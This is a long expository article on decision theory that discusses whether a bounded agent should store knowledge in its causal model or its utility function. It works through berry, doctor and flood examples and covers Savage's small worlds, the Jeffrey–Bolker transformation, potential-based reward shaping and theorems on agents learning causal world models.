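# Dividing knowledge between a causal model and a utility function when an agent's resources are limited

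## How a model and a utility function together produce a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or should choose, when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The standard theory divides what the agent uses to choose into a causal model and a utility function. The causal model gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a given action. The utility function gives each result a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that result. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

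Many facts can be captured by either the causal model or the utility function. An animal may eat a fruit because it expects the fruit to keep it healthy, or because it likes the taste. In the first case, the animal's causal model includes the fact that the fruit is nourishing, while in the second, a liking in its utility function leads it to the same choice. An agent with unlimited memory, time and knowledge could often make the same choices with either arrangement. For a bounded agent, which runs short of some of these, the arrangement can determine whether it chooses well or badly.

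### Expected utility and the do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the rule in one line in *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021). In slightly different notation, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(r | do(a)) × U(r),

where the sum runs over every possible result r. The "do" marks that the agent brings a about by its own action and does not merely observe it. Without that mark the rule gives absurd advice. People who visit doctors are more often seriously ill than people who do not, so an agent that used the ordinary conditional probability would, as Pearl points out, stay away from doctors in order to be healthy. It would also push up the needle of a barometer to keep off a storm.

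The do-operator removes the error by changing how the probability is calculated. A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines the probability of a whole state of affairs as a product with one factor for each variable, the probability of that variable given its direct causes. To compute the effect of setting a variable by hand, one fixes its value and removes its factor from the product. In the barometer example, air pressure drives both the needle and the storm. Pushing the needle removes the factor that links the needle to the pressure. The storm's factor depends only on the pressure, so the chance of a storm does not change. Evidential decision theorists still use the ordinary conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers that dispute,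 which concerns acts that are signs of something they do not cause.

An agent may also be unsure which causal graph is right. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (2019) describes how it can then average over the candidates. The agent computes the probability of each result under each graph and weights that probability by its confidence in the graph. Uncertainty about how the world works is therefore represented in the causal model, not in the utility function.

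A classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates in *Math for AI safety*, derives utilities from preferences between lotteries. If the preferences are complete, have no cycles or abrupt jumps, and do not change when the same third lottery is mixed into both options, then the agent behaves as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove a counterpart for interventions. If a person's preferences between interventions satisfy the paper's axioms, then some causal model, probability over background conditions and utility function together reproduce all of those preferences.

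An agent needs both a causal model and a utility function to make a choice. Levine illustrates this with a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal will still set the pizza down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the address. Faults in the utility function and faults in the model can be measured separately. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) defines a "misaligned" agent by the largest gap between its utility function and the correct one, and an "ignorant" agent by the error in its beliefs.

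### A berry, four probabilities and one number

A small invented case shows how the same knowledge can take two forms. An animal finds a berry and can eat it or leave it. Eating raises the chance that the animal has adequate vitamins from 0.5 to 0.8. With adequate vitamins the animal survives the season with probability 0.9, and without them with probability 0.6. The berry affects survival in no other way. Survival is worth 1 and death 0. The expected utilities are

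eating: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

leaving: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

so the animal does better to eat, by 0.09. That figure is the product of two differences. Eating adds 0.3 to the chance of adequate vitamins, and adequate vitamins add 0.3 to the chance of survival.

One animal could store the four probabilities and the utility of survival, and calculate 0.84 and 0.75 when it finds a berry. Another could store only the difference, 0.09, as a utility for eating, and it would also eat the berry, without having any notion of vitamins.

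When the only choice is between eating and leaving, the second animal would eat with any positive liking, not just 0.09. The size of the liking matters once something weighs against eating. Suppose a snake lives under the bush, going near it lowers the chance of survival by 0.05, and both animals know this and care about surviving. The first animal compares 0.79 with 0.75 and eats. The second compares a liking of 0.09 with a risk of 0.05 and also eats. If the snake lowers the chance of survival by 0.12 instead, both leave. An animal with a liking of 0.2 would still eat, and its chance of survival would be lower than if it had left. The value 0.09 therefore combines four probabilities into one number, on the same scale as survival. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes a similar observation about artificial agents, that a utility function which accurately specifies what an agent should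 do already amounts to significant knowledge about the environment.

### Final outcomes, intermediate utility and derived value

An animal can hold the number 0.09 as a derived value, which is a stored estimate, computed or learned earlier, of what eating leads to. It can also hold the number as an intermediate utility, which is a preference for eating itself.

Suppose the animal learns that it already has all the vitamins it can use. Eating and leaving now both give a survival chance of 0.9, so the derived value of eating drops to zero as soon as the animal recomputes it. The intermediate utility stays at 0.09, so the animal still wants the berry and will still pass the snake at a risk of 0.05 to get it. Given its utility function, this is not a mistake. An animal that had stored a derived value and not yet updated it would behave the same way for a while, but it would be acting on an estimate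 that its own knowledge contradicts.

Philosophers have a close relative of this distinction. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, separate the intrinsic utility of a thing, which the agent derives from nothing else, from its extrinsic utility, which the agent works out backward from the thing's effects. For a state A that may lead to B, the extrinsic utility is

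U(B) × P(B | A) + U(not B) × P(not B | A).

In the berry case, the calculation works backward from survival. It assigns a value of 0.9 to having adequate vitamins and 0.6 to lacking them, then uses these to assign 0.84 to eating. Similarly, in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person wants a hammer because they believe it will help to hang a picture.

A thing can have both kinds of utility. Kusser and Spohn give the example of money, which buys comfort and which some people also come to value for its own sake. Adding the two utilities can count the same benefit twice. An animal with the full causal model and an added liking of 0.09 would count the vitamins twice, scoring eating at 0.93 against 0.75, and would face a snake that reduced its utility by up to 0.18. Kusser and Spohn also warn that simple addition can fail when the strength of a desire itself changes what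 follows, as when a football fan's wish for a victory is part of what makes the victory enjoyable.

Whether a utility is intermediate depends on the standard used to judge the agent. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe food as a "primary" argument of utility, something people want as an end, and money as the most familiar "secondary" one. By the standard of natural selection, however, food is a means to producing offspring, and a built-in liking for it is an intermediate utility. A machine's ends can likewise be means by its designer's standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines the utility function as the designer's measure of performance, external to the agent, and allows for agents that contain no explicit version of it.

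Notation does not always show whether a number is a basic utility or a value derived from a causal model. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives its agents a utility function U over states and actions, then notes that U may itself be an expected utility over further consequences. In that case, U already contains a causal model in the form of derived values.

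### What an agent can run short of

Memory is the easiest limit to quantify. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical robot with beliefs and desires about just 50 independent propositions, each true or false. These can combine in 2^50 ways, more than a thousand trillion, and the robot needs a probability and a utility for every combination unless some assumption simplifies the problem.

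An agent may have all the knowledge it needs in memory and still lack the time to use it. The same notes give the example of a £100 prize for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Most people know the arithmetic needed to find the answer, 181 and 457, but would not finish in time. A limit on planning depth, the number of steps ahead for which the agent computes consequences, is a special case of this shortage. It matters a good deal for whether knowledge should go in the causal model or the utility function. A chess program has a perfect causal model in the rules of the game, and a very simple utility function, but it cannot follow most positions through to the end. An animal that looked only one step past eating the berry would predict vitamins but not survival, so if it attached utility to survival alone, eating the berry and leaving it would look equally worthless.

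Data can be scarce even when memory and time are plentiful. An animal learning from experience whether berries are worth eating would need about 160 cases of eating them and 160 of leaving them for the gap between survival rates of 0.84 and 0.75 to reach twice its standard error (the usual measure of how far chance throws off an estimate). It couldn't collect that many cases from its own survival, because the first failure would kill it. If it could sense its vitamin level, the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 would show after about 18 cases of each. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, goes further and argues that an individual with the right utility function can adapt to unknown odds using a rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities.

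The remaining limit concerns what an agent knows before it has any experience. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, regard this as the most important constraint on natural selection. Mutation can easily make an animal like carrots slightly more or less. Building a brain that knows about vitamin A and how it affects health and reproduction requires searching a vastly larger space of possible designs.

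These shortages need not occur together. The chess program has complete prior knowledge but too little time, while a newborn animal may have a large brain but almost no knowledge. If the argument for putting knowledge in the utility function is that the agent can plan only a short way ahead, it doesn't apply to an agent that plans well but has little data.

### Three meanings of "information"

Much of the debate concerns which arrangement needs less information, and authors measure information in different ways.

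The simplest measure is the number of parameters, meaning the separate numbers the agent has to store. The first animal needs five parameters for the berry, and the second needs one.

Description length is the length of the shortest full statement of what the agent knows, usually measured in bits. At two decimal places a probability takes about 7 bits, so the four probabilities take about 27. A complete description must also specify the variables and which affects which, which a count of parameters leaves out. Samuelson and Swinkels use description length informally when they say that a fairly complete basic grammar would fit in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of nutritional knowledge would fill thousands. The formal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Halpern and Piermont cite work that defines causality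 by the reduction in Kolmogorov complexity.

Shannon information, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) belongs to a line of work that models an agent's limits as a limited capacity for this kind of information. If half the berries in a wood are red and half brown, and an animal eats only the red ones, its choices carry one bit of information about colour. If it eats every berry, they carry none. These amounts are the same whether the animal's habit comes from five stored numbers or from one. An arrangement can therefore use little Shannon information but many parameters, so a claim that one placement "uses less information" is unclear unless its author names the measure.

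### The main views

One view, which goes back to Leonard Savage's idea of a "small world" (a simplified decision problem that leaves out detail), is that the line between model and utility is largely a convention, and that a fact can be moved from one to the other without changing any choice. Others hold that knowledge belongs in the causal model and that utility should attach only to final outcomes, so that an agent can use whatever it learns to pursue any goal. Evolutionary economists such as Samuelson, Swinkels, Rayo and Robson argue that if an animal can neither learn a fact in time nor inherit it as a belief, it should inherit a liking that reflects that fact. Some machine learning researchers similarly argue that if an artificial agent plans or learns imperfectly, its designer may get better behaviour by giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. Another view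 is that the utility function should determine what the model contains, so that an agent with limited capacity represents only the facts relevant to what it wants.

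## Why the division can be moved without changing choices

An animal that stores a single number for eating a berry can choose as well as one that stores four probabilities about vitamins and survival. Decision theorists and computer scientists have found several exact ways to change an agent's probabilities, utilities or both without changing its choices. Four of these results form the strongest argument that the line between causal model and utility function is partly a convention, though each depends on conditions that real agents often fail to meet.

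### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines a person who makes only one decision, how to live, after considering every possible turn of events. He calls this the grand world and admits that it is unrealistic. People actually divide it into small worlds, which leave out most of the detail. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites the two proverbs he used to mark the limits of this method: "look before you leap" for problems small enough to think through in advance, and "cross that bridge when you come to it" for the rest.

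In one of Savage's examples, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Having the convertible is a gamble, though the simplest analysis treats all three results as sure enjoyments. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and any car is a bad purchase if illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency. Savage therefore defines a result in the small world as an act in the grand world, and gives it the expected utility of that act.

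If G is a coarse result that covers several finer outcomes o, its utility is

U(G) = Σ P(o | G) × U(o).

Multiplying the utility of each coarse result by P(G) and adding up the products gives the expected utility of the full problem, because P(G) × P(o | G) is P(o). In the berry case, the utility 0.84 for eating replaces all four probabilities. This folding of probabilities into utilities also has no obvious starting point. Survival is valuable because of what an animal can do with it, so its utility of 1 already includes beliefs about later events. Savage suspected that nobody ever gets close to a result free of all uncertainty. If he was right, every utility people use in practice contains part of the causal model.

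One number can replace the detail only if it is right for every action under consideration. Suppose the animal passes a snake to reach the berry, and this lowers its chance of survival, given adequate vitamins, from 0.9 to 0.85. "Having adequate vitamins" then needs two utilities, one for when the animal gets them by passing the snake and one for when it gets them another way.

A utility that stands for beliefs can improve with further thought, much as a belief can. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends rational choice theory to agents that refine their values, using the same formalism for refining values as for gathering information.

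### Right utilities with wrong probabilities

Savage had a worry about his own construction. Suppose an agent's choices within a small world satisfy all his axioms, so that some probability Q and some utility function reproduce them. He proved that the utilities always come out right, in the sense that each coarse result can have its grand-world expected utility. The probabilities may not. If h is a better result than g, then

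Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the true grand-world probability and E is the expected value. Q exaggerates the probability of any event B in which the better result is worth more than usual.

Suppose that dry and wet seasons are equally likely, and that an animal without berries survives with probability 0.75 in either. Berries add 0.12 in a dry season and 0.06 in a wet one, so the average survival chance with berries is 0.84. A bush that bears fruit only in dry seasons raises the animal's overall chance of survival to 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.81. But if the animal uses the average of 0.84 as its utility for having berries and 0.75 for having none, the correct probability of one half gives the bush a value of only 0.795. The animal would then wrongly abandon the bush for a food that gives a survival chance of 0.80 in every season. To reach 0.81 with those utilities, it would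 have to believe that two seasons in three are dry.

Savage called a small world that satisfies the axioms a "pseudo-microcosm", and reserved "microcosm" for one whose probabilities are also correct. If the axioms hold and two results each have the same value in every state of the grand world, the small world is a microcosm. In the berry case, going without and eating the steady food are two such results. An animal offered the steady food as a prize would be indifferent between betting on a dry season and betting on a wet one, but with berries as the prize it would bet on a dry one. This violates the axiom that the choice of prize should not affect which event an agent bets on, which shows that the small world omits something important.

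The difficulty is that a result worth the same in every state is itself defined in terms of the grand world. Savage could point to safe cases, such as a lottery whose numbers have no bearing on how much the winner will enjoy a car. He thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to deceive anyone in practice, but he had no usable test for one and called this "ground for caution".

### Links between one small world and another

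A small world can also go wrong because it is connected to the agent's other affairs. Suppose a worker's firm is equally likely to fail or do well. She will have £10,000 next year if it fails and £40,000 if it does well, and her utility is the square root of her total money. A ticket that pays £38,400 if the firm fails raises her expected utility by 60, while one that pays the same sum if the firm does well raises it by 40. The two tickets are identical in a small world that lists only the prizes and their odds, so no utility for the prize can explain why she prefers the first.

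*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (Bordley and Hazen, 1992) shows more generally that Savage's axioms, applied to the full problem, justify maximizing expected utility within a small world only if its lotteries are probabilistically independent of those in other small worlds. Without independence, the best rule for the small world can be nonlinear. Special cases include a model by Bell with terms for elation and disappointment, and one by Allais that depends on the mean and variance. Economists had proposed such models to describe people who seem to violate expected utility. An agent can therefore make up for a correlation missing from its model, but it may have to change how it combines probabilities with utilities, not just the utilities.

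Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a bounded agent can safely ignore what it has not thought of. Let u₁ be the utility of the part of life that the agent considers and u₂ the utility of the part it overlooks. Their first condition is that total utility has the form

U = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂,

where k is a constant and both 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ are positive. Their second condition is that the uncertain events in the two parts are independent. If k is zero, the parts simply add up and the second condition is unnecessary. Otherwise 1 + kU equals (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂), and independence lets the agent take the expectation of each factor separately. In both cases, the choice that is best for the part it considers also belongs to the best overall plan.

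One utility function that qualifies is 1 − e^(−αx), where x is an amount of money. With this function, a person's attitude to a given gamble does not change with wealth. The worker's square-root utility function does not qualify, and her tickets are not independent of her salary. Grant and Quiggin also show that if the conditions hold at every stage, an agent that gradually becomes aware of new possibilities will not regret its earlier choices, except because of new information about which possibilities came true. They consider such conditions especially useful for an agent that reasons carefully, because formal analysis is so demanding that it can usually include only a few considerations.

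Regrouping results without changing a gamble's value also depends on using the expected-utility rule. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, allows a rational agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) take r(p) = p² and a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. Its value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Merging the lower two outcomes into a single result with its own risk-weighted value of 1/4 reduces the gamble's value to 4/9. Under ordinary expected utility, the value is 1 either way.

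The difference affects the example that Buchak's theory is best known for handling. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sums, the risk-weighted theory also ranks the sure million higher, by 1 to 0.9901. But a million dollars does not determine how a life turns out. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the theory ranked the gamble higher, by 0.900 to 0.887. A standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious r restore the usual preference, but they consider such a predictable life implausible. An agent that follows such a theory cannot freely move detail out of its model, because its choices may depend on how much detail remains.

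### Multiplying probabilities and dividing utilities

The next result requires no regrouping. Let s be a state, meaning some condition the agent does not control, and let U(x, s) be the utility of getting x in that state. Choose any positive number c(s) for each state and make two changes:

P′(s) = c(s) × P(s) / C, where C = Σ c(s) × P(s)

U′(x, s) = U(x, s) / c(s)

The two c(s) terms cancel when we multiply probability by utility. Every expected utility is divided by the same number C, so the ranking of actions does not change. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the new utility of x can vary with the state even if the old one did not.

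Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives an example that follows Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. In dollars and euros, the example is of a person who is indifferent between winning a dollar if an event happens and winning a dollar if it does not. If a dollar is worth the same to the person either way, they must think the event has probability 1/2. But if a dollar will buy one euro when the event happens and half a euro when it does not, the person is also indifferent between one euro if it happens and half a euro if it does not. If it is instead a euro that is worth the same to them either way, they must think the event has probability 1/3. The person's choices fit both descriptions. The same ambiguity made dry seasons appear to have probability 2/3 when berries were the currency.

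Savage's axioms seem to yield a unique probability only because analysts assume that the utility function does not vary with the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, describes this assumption as a convention that the axioms do not imply. The usual framework also assumes that any result could occur in any state. In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) call this second assumption "miraculous" in many cases, including some of Savage's own, and derive a version of his theorem without it.

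This freedom covers only states that the agent cannot influence. Suppose a farmer can build a flood bank. Without it, the chance of a flood is 0.5, and the utility is 0.2 with a flood and 1 without one. The bank lowers the chance of a flood to 0.2, but its cost lowers the utility of a flood-free year to 0.65, while the utility of a flood stays at 0.2. The expected utility is 0.60 without the bank and 0.56 with it, so the farmer should not build it. If c is 2 for a flood and 1 otherwise, the rescaled values are 0.40 without the bank and 0.47 with it, which reverses the choice. This happens because C, the number by which one divides, is 1.5 without the bank and 1.2 with it.

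Baccelli proves a more general result, which goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze. It assumes that influencing the states doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, and that utility may depend on the state, but in the same way for every act. If the agent's acts produce as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states, no other combination of probabilities and state-dependent utilities fits its choices. With two states, two different distributions are enough. An agent's beliefs about the effects of its own actions are therefore harder to exchange for utility than its beliefs about things it can't influence, such as the weather. Baccelli also shows that some alternatives to expected utility theory restrict the exchange even when the agent has no influence over the states.

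### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

A more radical exchange is possible in the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It makes no initial division between states, actions and results. Probabilities and utilities both apply to propositions, which include "I visit the doctor" as well as "I am ill". The utility V of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by ordinary conditional probability. For any proposition X, one can replace P and V with

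P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

and keep the ranking of all propositions. Four constants, a, b, c and d, fix the change, subject to three conditions. The quantity cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition with positive probability, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. It must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Finally, ad − bc must be positive, which ensures that V′ rises whenever V does.

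This works because both P and P × V add up across propositions that exclude each other. The new probability P′ and the new product P′ × V′, which equals P × (aV + b), are both linear combinations of these two quantities, so they add up as well, and V′ is a proper average under P′. If c is zero, the transformation only changes the zero point and unit of utility. If c is not zero, some of the old utility becomes part of the new probability. This requires utility to have an upper or a lower bound, since otherwise cV + d would be negative somewhere.

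Suppose, for example, that half of all people are ill, and that ill people usually visit the doctor while healthy people usually do not. A visit helps the ill and slightly inconveniences the healthy. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.25 and d = 1.8. The average utility over all four combinations is 3.2, and −0.25 × 3.2 + 1.8 = 1, as the second condition requires.

| Combination | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
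| Ill, visits the doctor | 0.40 | 2 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| Well, visits the doctor | 0.10 | 4 | 0.08 | 5.00 |
| Ill, stays at home | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Well, stays at home | 0.40 | 5 | 0.22 | 9.09 |

The second set of numbers describes a more pessimistic person, who puts the chance of illness at 0.7 rather than 0.5 and cares much more about the difference between the better outcomes. Both people still rank the options the same way. The first person's utility is 2.4 for visiting and 4 for staying at home, and the second person's is 2 for visiting and 5 for staying at home.

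Both of them therefore stay at home. Causal decision theorists object that this is the bad advice the do-operator is meant to prevent. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework can accommodate either rule, and that a causal theorist can use its probabilities differently. But the causal rule, which uses the same chance of illness for both options, gives different advice after the transformation. With the original numbers, it gives 3 for visiting and 2.5 for staying at home, so the person should go. With the transformed numbers, it gives 2.58 for visiting and 2.73 for staying at home, so the person should stay.

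An agent that predicts the effects of its actions with a causal model cannot rely on this exchange, except in the trivial case where c is zero. It can still use the rescaling for states it cannot affect. For example, doubling the weight on illness and halving the utilities of both options when ill gives 2 for visiting and 1.67 for staying at home, which preserves the causal ranking.

### Rewards that cancel out over time

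The fourth result comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent moves through a series of states, following a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. It tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Designers often add a "shaping" reward to encourage progress, but this can backfire. If a robot earns a point for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

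Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The robot now loses on a step back what it gained on the step forward, apart from the effect of γ. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting, which is that the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

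The proof is short. Along any path that starts in state s₀, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change the state it started in, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policies stay the best. A designer can therefore put knowledge about which states are promising into the reward without changing what the ideal agent does.

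Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, only potential-based shaping is sure to preserve the optimal policies. A designer who knows more has other options, since Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that some rewards outside the standard potential-based form preserve the optimal policies of a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes the full set of reward changes that preserve a particular environment's optimal policies.

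The cancellation requires the process to go on forever or to end in a final state with a fixed potential. If the process stops after n steps, the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where the agent finishes, so the agent may choose a worse policy to finish in a state with a high potential.

### The same reward for a limited agent

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but a learner with limited experience may never find one. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action and corrects it after each experience. Given the same experiences, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on such a learner as raising its initial estimates in each state by that state's Φ. The shaping acts as prior knowledge, which matters a great deal early on and less as experience accumulates.

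This prior knowledge can also do harm. Forbes and colleagues tested several policy-preserving methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need an extra bonus for exploring. An ordinary exploration bonus can distort the agent's behaviour, for example by leading it to seek out danger because it is novel. The established methods for removing that distortion kept the optimal policies intact, so they would not harm an ideal agent, but they hampered learning so much that none of them outperformed the unmodified bonus.

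If an agent with limited planning depth adds up shaped rewards only n steps ahead, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in its calculation, just as it does when the process stops early. The agent then behaves as if Φ(sₙ) were the value of everything that happens after those n steps, which may or may not help, depending on Φ.

The best choice is the optimal value function V\*, which gives each state the expected total reward of acting optimally from there on. With Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

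E[R + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s).

This is zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise, so an agent that looks just one step ahead and picks the largest expected reward acts optimally. Finding V\* still takes either a good causal model and a lot of planning or long trial and error, but the agent itself only needs to predict the next state. An approximation of V\* can be enough. If Φ is never off by more than ε, the one-step agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in expected total reward, although this bound becomes loose as γ approaches 1. Designers can use this when choosing rewards for agents with limited planning.

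In the berry example, an animal that looks only one step ahead has no reason to eat if only survival is rewarded. Suppose instead that the potentials are the optimal values, which are 0.84 before the choice, 0.9 with adequate vitamins and 0.6 without them, and that there is no discounting. The expected potential is 0.84 after eating and 0.75 after leaving, so eating scores 0, leaving scores −0.09, and the animal eats. An animal that could plan all the way to survival would eat the berry under either reward.

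## The case for keeping knowledge in the causal model

On one view, every capable agent should work like the animal that can plan all the way to survival. That animal needs to assign utility only to final outcomes, because its causal model contains everything about how those outcomes come about.

The main argument for keeping knowledge in the causal model is that one model can serve many goals. In the berry case, a scientist studying vitamin deficiency who wanted the opposite result could use the same four probabilities to work out that withholding the berry raises the chance of a deficiency from 0.2 to 0.5. The single number 0.09 would not help, because the scientist could not recover the separate probabilities from it.

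Richens and Everitt (2024) state the point generally in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over its variables, even after a known change to the environment. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret (the expected utility lost by not following the best policy) grows in proportion to the error. In the berry case, the expected utility of an action is 0.6 + 0.3p, where p is the chance of adequate vitamins, so an animal whose estimates of p are off by at most ε loses at most 0.6ε.

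The other argument is that evidence can correct a model. Suppose the animal eats twenty berries and has adequate vitamins after only eight. If it lowers its probability of having adequate vitamins after eating from 0.8 to 0.4, the value of eating falls to 0.72, which is less than the 0.75 for leaving, and it stops eating. It has to change only one of its four probabilities, because a causal model keeps a separate factor for each variable. An animal with an intermediate utility for eating would keep eating, because a liking is not a prediction and the results from the twenty berries could not contradict it.

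An agent can learn about utility too. Halpern and Piermont (2026) make utility a variable inside the causal model and study how a surprise leads the agent to revise that model. If utility has causes like any other variable, a disappointing berry is evidence about the world, and the agent can ask whether that berry was unusual or whether its own beliefs about the effects of berries were wrong.

By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building a representation of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write in *General agents contain world models* that much of the later success of "model-free" learning seemed to support his view. They and others have since proved theorems that count against that view. The theorems assume that an agent performs well across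 a range of situations, and show how much of the environment an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices alone.

### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal graph. Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable, shifting it, flipping it or hiding it from the agent. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise in the new conditions. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who cannot learn its effects by making random decisions and watching the results.

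The theorem mainly assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables on which utility depends, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also assumes that the observer knows the utility function. If the agent chooses optimally under every such change, and under every random mixture of these changes, its choices almost always determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions require an unlikely coincidence. For example, a variable might affect how widely the payoffs vary but not their average, so it would not affect the agent's choices.

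The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a farmer can plant rice, which pays 1 if the field floods and 0 otherwise, or wheat, which pays 1 if the field stays dry and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to find p, the probability of a flood when a sluice gate is shut. If the farmer knows that the gate is shut, she plants wheat. If she knows that someone will flood the field directly, she plants rice. The observer now offers a mixture of the two. With probability q someone shuts the gate, and otherwise someone floods the field. The expected payoffs are

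wheat: q(1 − p)

rice: qp + (1 − q)

and they are equal when q = 1 / (2(1 − p)). If the farmer chooses optimally and switches from rice to wheat at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.2. Suppose the observer repeats the test with the gate open, and the switch comes at about 0.83. The chance of a flood is then 0.4, so opening the gate makes floods more likely. By holding all the variables but one fixed and repeating the procedure, the observer can find the direct causes of each variable. This works even for variables that the farmer never sees.

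Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version of their result. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, each recovered probability is within γ(δ) of its true value. This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

The theorem supports the argument about many goals even though the agent in it has only one. If that agent copes with every change, its policy contains enough information to find the best policy for any other goal that depends on the same variables. But the agent need not know about variables that don't affect its own goal. A farmer who cares only about crops, for example, need not know about variables that have no influence on them.

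The berry case does not meet the first condition, because eating changes the vitamin level that survival depends on. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and its transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another after each action) never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its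 chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can extract a probability from such an agent by giving it a choice between two predictions. Suppose a robot's attempt to grip a part succeeds with probability 0.8, and the observer does not know this. The observer sets the robot the following goal for some number k:

- either start with the action "grip", and then succeed in at most k of the next ten attempts,
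- or start with the action "wait", and then succeed in more than k of the next ten attempts.

The first action only commits the robot to one prediction or the other and doesn't affect the later attempts. The robot has to make all ten attempts, and it can't improve its chances by gripping badly, because the goal specifies the action, so it can only choose the more likely prediction.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
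|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Wait |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Grip |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Grip |

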